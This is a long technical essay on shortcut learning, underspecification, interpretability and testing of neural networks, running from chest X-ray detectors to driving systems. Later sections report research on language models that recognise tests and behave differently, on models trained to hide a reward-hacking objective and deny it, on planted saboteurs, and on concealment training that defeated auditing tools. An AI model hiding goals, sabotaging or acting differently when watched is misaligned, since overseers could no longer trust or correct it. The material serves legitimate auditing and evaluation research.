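In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays to see what they relied on. Their first data set followed common practice, with 408 positive images collected mainly from the figures of scientific articles and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second used positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the first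 set did well on held-out images from it, but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish set also did much worse on the first set, although the sources of the Spanish images seemed far better matched.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks and networks trained to report only COVID-19 showed the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This made it unlikely that the networks were failing merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

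Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, often highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, and those for the negative image rose by a factor of about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

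DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. The networks lost half of this performance at the new hospitals, and part of the remaining half could come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, the patients' position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. The researchers also showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, in images from hospitals not included in their training data. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much these cues contributed.

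A model can perform much worse on a second data set, even one from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one collection from their institution and 0.67 on another, gathered over an overlapping period. Such a drop is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause.

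Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called detectives, that each detect one named property, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images in a collection, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. Tests with these detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early collection compiled by computer scientists, but found none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested.

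### Medical imaging since 2025

Larger and more general models have not ended the problem. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists scanners, imaging protocols, patient demographics and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts. Several can be present at once, and correcting for one leaves the others in place. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks to separate disease features from several spurious features at a time, by minimising the information the two groups share. They report that this reduced reliance on the shortcuts in X-rays and magnetic resonance images.

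A standard test case is pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues explained in 2018 that this is dangerous because a patient who has just arrived in the emergency room has no drain yet, and the network may miss the disease.

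Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, on pneumothorax and enlarged hearts. They kept the image network fixed and trained 17 simple classifiers on its signals at successive depths. The classifiers at the end of the network had high AUCs but poor calibration, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal this fault.

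Models that answer written questions about images may also be able to guess the answer from the wording of the question. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), accuracy on the standard sets of medical questions overstates how well these models interpret images. A tester can check whether a model relies on the image by keeping the question and substituting an image with a different correct answer. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably made little use of the image. The paper's training method uses real images that look similar but have different labels, so that a model has to use the image to answer correctly for both.

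### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia experiment, relying on the hospital helped the network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied cases in which a shortcut need not help. In these cases, known as underspecification, networks with the same held-out score may rely on the right features or on shortcuts. Nothing in the training procedure favours either, so the outcome depends on arbitrary details. DeGrave had the same difficulty when he rebuilt the COVID-19 detectors. He told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the published directions could lead to "a whole range of models" because training is partly random.

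D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect by training the same network many times. They held the data, the architecture and the training procedure constant, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines things like the network's starting weights. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already learned from a much bigger collection, and finished its training thirty times from the same starting point, varying the seed and the initial values. Then they gave every copy stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

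| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Distribution shift explains the drop in the averages, while underspecification appears in the standard deviations. The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its score on pixelated ones. In the brightness row, the copies hardly differed. Because the variation depends on the condition, a developer has to measure it for each condition that matters.

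The medical results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the ordinary test, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one. The researchers also tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on four skin types and found more variation than expected on one of them (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in nine, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

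To test for shortcuts in language models, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, and adapted each one twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The hundred models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, so how strongly a model relied on the stereotype depended only on the random seed used in training.

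More accurate models were hardly more likely to rely on the shortcut. Without a suitable stress test, all hundred models look equally good. A developer who has such a test can train several copies and choose one that relies less on the shortcut, with little or no loss of accuracy.

An assessor therefore needs evidence about the specific weights used in the product, as well as the data and process that produced them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how serious underspecification is for a given task by counting the distinct models a developer can train to fit the data. A high count would indicate that the data does not determine much of the model's behaviour.

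### What a tester has to suspect first

The X-ray studies and the seed experiments used a handful of checks that other testers can copy. Most require somebody to have thought of the correlation beforehand:

| Check | Must the tester suspect the correlation? | How a shortcut can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data from another site | No | The correlation also holds at the new site |
| Compare the scores of subgroups and report the worst | Yes, and somebody has to label the subgroups | The affected group is too small, or nobody labelled it |
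| Remove the suspected feature or swap it between images | Yes | Other parts of the image carry the same information |
| Train again on data balanced for the feature | Yes | Other features remain unbalanced |
| Train several copies and compare their answers | No | All the copies use the same shortcut |

Testing at another site is the most useful check when nobody knows what to look for. Its main weakness is that it can miss correlations that hospitals share. Hospitals almost everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains, so a network that detects drains instead of the condition itself may pass in every hospital and still miss pneumothorax in patients who have not yet been given a drain, who need the diagnosis most.

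A subgroup test exposes a network that detects only chest drains instead of pneumothorax. Suppose 800 of 1,000 X-rays with pneumothorax show a drain. The network would find 80% of the cases overall but none of the 200 without a drain. The test requires a label for every drain, which hospital records may not contain, and enough untreated patients to measure an error rate.

Swapping a feature gives the most direct evidence that a particular model responds to it, but the tester needs a control, because any edit makes an image slightly unnatural and the network might react to that instead. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as their control. Removing a feature can also give false reassurance. If a tester blanks out the metal token and the output of a hospital-dependent network hardly changes, the network may still be recognising the hospital from the rest of the image.

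Balanced data can prevent a hidden correlation. Zech and colleagues showed that this can work with a dataset that had equal pneumonia rates, but they had to leave out most of their images to assemble it. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital collect both positive and negative cases from the start. If the data already exists, a developer can train the network so that it doesn't carry information about a specified feature. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), that feature was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the network did better at an outside hospital than one trained in the ordinary way.

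*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to automate the step of suspecting a hidden correlation. A program splits an image network's internal signals into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate X-rays with pneumothorax from the rest. A language model then scores how spurious each of these seems. In one version, the researchers asked it to look for tubes and drains. In another, they asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of the disease, so nobody had to name the drain. This is a relatively easy case, because medical researchers have written about the drain shortcut for years and the language model may well have learned about it from them. A shortcut that no publication had described, like Mount Sinai's inverted colours, would be a harder and more informative test.

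### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the X-ray studies, a person who knew what to look for could find the shortcut in the image. Experiments on "subliminal learning" in language models suggest that this isn't always possible. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended their experiments. The procedure has four steps:

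1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until they have 10,000 clean examples.
3. They train a second model, the student, on those examples. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

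Some students name the teacher's animal far more often than before. Again, this is probably because training reinforces whatever predicts the data. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher produces, and a student that takes on the same preference can predict those digits better. A reviewer who reads the 10,000 lists will find only numbers. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues, who located the signal in the few places where teacher and student would choose different digits. Leaving those places out of training eliminated the effect, but finding them requires access to the teacher.

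The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, whose size is called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion fits the open models they studied, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

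The student's answers also depended on the system prompt, a short text that precedes the conversation and usually tells the model what it is. The following table is for students of wolf-loving teachers at rank 8. All of them started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the figures are the share of answers that mention a wolf:

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
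|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In every column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest figure. Changing one sentence takes the student in the bottom row from almost never mentioning wolves to almost always mentioning them. In students trained with that prompt, switching off the correction at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect.

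A tester who looks only for the teacher's exact trait may also miss related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours with the same Qwen model. A teacher's preference for one colour often made the student more likely to choose related colours as well, and the transfers formed clear clusters.

A preference for a particular animal is harmless, and a dangerous habit might not pass on as easily. Developers who train a model on another model's output can't rely on reading that output to find such traits, so they need records of which model produced it and what instructions it was given.

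### When the test itself is a cue

The student in the bottom row would pass a test for wolf answers if the testers used the Qwen prompt, but would fail constantly in a product that used the ChatGPT prompt. This can happen whenever the test differs from real use in a feature that the behaviour depends on, even if the student doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

A language model that recognises tests would create the same problem for purpose-built safety evaluations in general. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, and they often describe invented companies or end with instructions about the format of the answer. If developers correct bad behaviour mainly on inputs like these, looking like a test becomes a feature that predicts correction. Training can then produce a model that behaves well on inputs that look like tests and differently on others, just as it produced networks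 that predicted pneumonia from the hospital.

Testers need to measure separately whether a model can recognise a test and whether it behaves differently when it does. For the first, they can give the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones, ask it how likely each is to be a test, and calculate the AUC. A high AUC would not show that the model acts on the difference. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but the evidence that this affected the diagnosis came from the sets with different pneumonia rates. For a language model, testers can do the equivalent experiment by keeping the task the same, changing only the signs of a test, for example by replacing an invented company with a real customer's wording, and comparing how often the model misbehaves.

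In this experiment, as in every swap, the testers can only change signs they have thought of. They can reduce this problem by taking tasks from real use and keeping the product's system prompt and tools, which leaves fewer differences for a model to detect.

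## Looking inside the model: tracing behaviour to inputs, training examples and components

Looking inside a model might suggest features to swap that nobody had thought of. It might also replace part of the missing trace between requirements, design, code and tests. Researchers have looked for a substitute for that trace in the pixels that affect an answer, the training examples behind it, and the signals inside the network.

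### Which parts of the input mattered

An attribution map gives each part of one input a score for its effect on the network's answer. Occlusion is the simplest way to make one. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a street photograph a score of 0.95 for "pedestrian". A tester covers a small square of the picture with grey, runs the detector again and records how far the score falls. If the square hides the person's legs and the score falls to 0.30, that square gets 0.65 on the map. A square of sky that lowers the score only to 0.94 gets 0.01. A grid of 20 by 20 squares takes 400 runs.

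A gradient map takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards. It measures how fast the score $S$ would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

For a model that only adds two weighted inputs, $S=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the map is the pair of weights. In a deep network, the map differs from image to image and shows only the effect of tiny changes. When a detector is already certain, a small change to a pixel barely affects the score, so the map can be faint where the pedestrian stands. One way to avoid this problem is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score itself back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score.

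*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image statistically. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) Both classifiers had excellent test scores on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On some horse pictures, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map marked a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

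The researchers then tested the suspicion. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's decision weakened considerably, while the network's was almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Thousands of maps are too many to study by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in portrait pictures, and tags in landscape pictures. The program also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. Software had padded the pictures' edges to make them square, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue padding in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all twenty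 classes by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. This method has an advantage over the swap tests on X-rays because nobody had to suspect the padding beforehand.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several types of map by deliberately damaging the network. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A network damaged in either way can't recognise anything in a new picture, so a map that explains what the network learned from proper training should change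 a great deal.

| Type of map | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gradient; GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | The map changed, so the method passed |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided GradCAM | The map stayed the same however many layers were random, so the method failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | The map still looked similar, but which pixels counted for and which against the answer changed completely |

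Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which leaves mostly outlines. Adebayo and colleagues obtained very similar pictures from an edge detector, which involves no trained model. The outline of a bird is therefore weak evidence that the network used the bird, though a reviewer will naturally read it that way.

The bottom row raises doubts about Lapuschkin's method, because one common version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying gradient by input in a simple class of networks. But cutting and pasting the tag tested the classifier itself, so the finding about the source tags would hold even if the map had been right only by chance.

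*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes these checks, showing that their outcome depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains one large object, a random network and a trained one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, with maps that marked the right object and differed from a random network's. A method that fails the original checks may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing them shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. The developers of a pedestrian detector could run these tests before relying on any map.

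Even a correct map does not make a network traceable. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) mentions a steering network whose maps marked lanes, road edges and parked cars. That is reassuring, but it does not link requirements to parts of the network, in either direction. The paper concludes that nobody has proven interpretability methods complete enough to provide the traceability that ISO 26262 demands, and that designers mainly use them to improve networks, not to support a safety assessment.

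### Which training examples mattered

If the training data has replaced the requirements, developers should be able to trace an answer to the examples that produced it. Influence functions are meant to identify those examples. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's error on a test input would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again.

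Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the error on example $z$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average error over $n$ training examples. Removing the example $z$ changes the error on a test input $z_{\text{test}}$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right describes how the training example pulls on the weights, and the gradient on the left describes how the test error changes when the weights move. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. Its inverse accounts for how firmly the other examples hold the weights in place. A positive result means that the training example helped reduce the test error.

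A model with a single weight shows how good the estimate is. Suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, with half the squared distance as its error. Nine of the numbers average 4 and the tenth is 14, so the overall average is 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the tenth number is $5-14=-9$. The formula estimates that removing the tenth number will change the average by $-0.9$. The true change is $-1$, from 5 to 4.

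The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. With a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training found the single best setting of the weights, but training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and there are many minima it could have approached.

Researchers therefore check the predictions by retraining. They might train a network on each of a hundred random halves of the training set and record its error on one test picture. For each half, they add up the predicted effects of the examples left out, then correlate these totals with the recorded errors. The random seed also affects the error, so they need to average several runs per half or hold the seed constant to see the effect of the data.

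Results on deep networks were disappointing for years. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom write that the estimates of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their own method calculates the effect of each example through the entire training run, and its predictions come close to the measured changes. But it needs a backward pass through the whole run for each output under study, which takes a lot of computation. The largest models cannot practically be retrained often enough to check such estimates. This applies to the approximate influences that Roger Grosse and colleagues calculated in 2023 for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

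A more modest kind of trace has since become possible. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model with its training data, code and every intermediate version. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and two machines that repeat the same training normally get increasingly different results. Donaghy and colleagues removed this variation, so anyone can repeat a single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result, and many auditors can check the whole run by dividing the steps among themselves.

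With this record, an auditor can confirm that the developer trained on the declared data in the declared way. The record doesn't explain why the model gives a particular answer, just as a recording of a programmer's keystrokes would show where a line of code came from but not what it does. It should still help researchers find such explanations. If a researcher repeats part of the training without one example, any difference in the result must come from leaving out that example, not from rounding.

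When developers add a few hundred wheelchair pictures to a detector's training set, a reliable influence function could show them which of their old test results are likely to change. It would cover only the test pictures they already have, so the detector could still stop detecting a kind of cyclist not shown in those pictures, without any warning.

### Which internal components mattered

Inside a network, a layer's output is a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom has a single meaning, because networks represent more concepts than they have units and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a weighted sum of fixed patterns $d_i$:

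$$h\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Training penalises both the error of this reconstruction and the use of many patterns at once. The patterns are called features, and there may be tens of thousands of them. As a result of the penalty, only a few dozen have a weight $z_i$ above zero for any one word. A researcher then collects the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "Texas".

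Circuit tracing estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draws these connections as a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is much stronger evidence than the graph alone.

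This method comes closest to the middle levels of the V-model, because it shows intermediate parts that a reviewer can name. But each graph covers one prompt, and part of the activity always remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No one wrote a requirement for any feature, so in NASA's terms every feature begins as an orphan, and there are far too many for a team to decide on each.

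### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. They trained a language model to pursue a secret aim and to deny it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the aim to investigate.

The aim was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty of these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

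Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to the data. That is plausible, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, and one team is a small sample.

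The data was also unusual in containing documents that described the biases in plain English, so a search for the right words could find them. The X-ray archives contained no document stating that the metal tokens predicted pneumonia.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, so researchers turned to AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with the full set of tools found the aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the data and looking at internal features were both key to success. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so these rates may be too high.

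Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Conversational tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked on the rebuilt one. One such trick, having the model complete a third-person description of an assistant, had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original. The researchers also found one internal feature that became active where the rebuilt model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimals or recommending films. But in the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry. A blind auditor might well have overlooked it, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell without running a new auditing game.

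A larger comparison gives internal tools less credit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI agent different tools to find them. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. With conversation alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The best tool, at 58.0%, used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. In one case the internal tools did make a large difference. The model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent had 16 attempts with each tool:

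| Tool added to conversation | Attempts that found the bias |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 14 |
| Varied openings from a second model | 15 |

How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered more than most of the tools did. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it. When models trained on examples had also been given the stronger of two kinds of training to conceal the behaviour, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviour that a model picks up from ordinary data is more like behaviour learned from examples, since nobody writes documents describing it.

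An auditor may not need internal tools to catch a model that does not hide its sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless. A human auditor read the most suspicious conversations that an automated agent had generated and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary flagged only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the evidence against the other two.

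All these games involve behaviour that researchers planted, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examined three planted aims, including promoting an invented dessert brand, and the feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. The ranking compared texts that showed the aim with texts that didn't, so it required someone to know the aim already.

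Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that models had acquired on their own. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a small function, `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

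Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for reading a model's activations help predict such results. A second language model read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour, either from the text alone or with one of three such tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions, for either of two target models or with predictors from any of three companies. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour. But when edits did change the behaviour, a check of one tool's output found a statement that the detail *caused* the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The tools could read activations but not alter them, so methods that intervene, such as circuit tracing, might do better.

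### One output and every input

If all of these tools worked perfectly, an assessor could get a true and complete explanation of why the detector reported a pedestrian in one photograph. But the detector is required to report *every* pedestrian within 40 metres, in any photograph the camera might take inside the ODD. Unlike the line of code behind the braking rule, each explanation covers only one case, however many explanations the assessor collects. To extend them to other photographs, the assessor would again have to assume that the detector treats similar scenes similarly.

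Defenders of these tools can answer that an explanation may be useful without covering everything. A single good example is enough to show that a model relies on a wrong feature, although showing that it relies on the right features for all inputs takes an argument about all of them. One map of a horse picture raised the suspicion about source tags, and a test with one picture of a Ferrari confirmed it. Similarly, the tester learned where to look from the coverage record that revealed the wiper branch, even though the record didn't prove the braking code correct.

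That answer is right if somebody follows up the suspicion. Once Lapuschkin and colleagues knew about the tag, a developer could count the tagged pictures in the training data, remove the tags, retrain, and add a tagged car to the permanent test set. The requirement "a source tag must not affect the answer" would then be linked to data and a test, but still not to the weights. An assessor should give much less weight to a file of maps in which the network always seems to look at the right object. An edge detector might have produced some of those maps, and even the accurate ones cover only the pictures somebody chose to explain.

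## Tests and proofs for sudden changes in behaviour

A passed test, like an explanation of the detector's output for one photograph, applies to similar scenes only if the detector treats them similarly. Testers have no readable code to check, so they need some other reason to believe that behaviour doesn't change suddenly between the cases they test. A behavioural discontinuity is a large change in behaviour that follows a small change in the input or the training data.

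### Between two passed tests

Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian at 20 metres a score of 0.9, gives the same pedestrian 0.9 again at 30 metres, and reports anything above 0.5. Whether it would also report her at 25 metres depends on how fast the score can change. Let $L$ be the most it can change per metre, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant, and let $h$ be the distance between tests. No untested distance $x$ is more than $h/2$ from the nearest tested one, $x_i$, so the scores satisfy

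$$|s(x)-s(x_i)|\le \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

With $L=0.02$ and $h=10$, the margin is 0.1, so the score is at least 0.8 everywhere between the two tests and the detector cannot miss her there. With $L=1$, the margin is 5, which is useless for a score that runs from 0 to 1. The tester would have to run a test every 20 centimetres to get the margin back to 0.1.

More inputs make this much worse. If the score depends on $d$ inputs and can change by $L$ per unit of each, a point in the middle of the grid can differ from the nearest test in all of them at once, and the margin becomes $dLh/2$. To keep it at 0.1, the tester has to space the tests more closely as well as cover more combinations. Here are the numbers for $L=0.02$ and inputs that each range over 40 units:

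| Inputs | Spacing | Values per input | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 13 million billion |

A small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs. Even if each input could take only its darkest or brightest value, the number of tests needed to cover every combination would have 2,442 digits.

The tester also needs a value for $L$. The steepest change seen in testing is only a lower limit, and relying on it is unsafe because testing may have missed a steeper one. The tester can calculate a safe upper limit from the weights by multiplying together the most that each layer could enlarge a difference, but the result is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers that could each triple a difference give $3^{10}=59{,}049$, even if the network never comes near that in practice.

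Knowledge of the physical task sometimes helps more than smoothness does. If a car that starts braking at a lower speed is never going faster after the same distance, one successful stop from 50 km/h shows that it can also stop from every lower speed. Li and colleagues show how far conditions like this could cut the number of driving tests. However, the autopilots they tested mostly failed a related condition, that a car should brake the same way from a given speed however it reached that speed. Apollo, an open driving system from Baidu, slowed through 27.5 metres per second when stopping from 30. When it started at 27.5, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed in the first run. Autoware, another open system, needed 22.1 metres more.

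An autopilot called Carla crashed because of the same inconsistency. In one test, its car started 11.05 metres from an intersection at 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of an approaching car. When the researchers started a new test from a state the car had passed through on that run, the autopilot accelerated less and the two cars collided.

Some autopilots also passed a hard test and then failed an easier one. The four that use a single learned system did this in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenario types. Of the four modular autopilots, only Apollo did, in 3.9% of its lane changes. All eight are openly available, so the rates may not apply to commercial cars. But Apollo and Autoware are modular, so the sudden changes in behaviour aren't confined to end-to-end learned networks.

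Failures were far more common at the point where a car should switch from waiting to going. At intersections with yield signs, one learned autopilot failed 71.5% of the test cases at this point. Testers can calculate roughly where the point lies from the car's acceleration and braking, so boundary-value analysis still works when the boundary comes from physics instead of the code.

### Small changes to a picture

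Testers who can't try every input between their test cases can still search those inputs for failures. The altered bus image in Koopman and Wagner's slides is an adversarial example, an input with a calculated change that is too slight to notice but makes the network give a wrong answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) why such small changes can have large effects. Take one unit that adds up the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each multiplied by $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Now move every value by $1/255$, a single brightness step. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by

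$$\frac{0.01}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.015.$$

If every step goes in the direction of its weight, the effects add up instead:

$$\frac{0.01}{255}\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9.$$

The calculated change has 388 times the effect of the random one, though both alter each pixel by the same amount. A detector that passes thousands of tests with random noise may therefore still fail on a calculated change of one brightness step per pixel.

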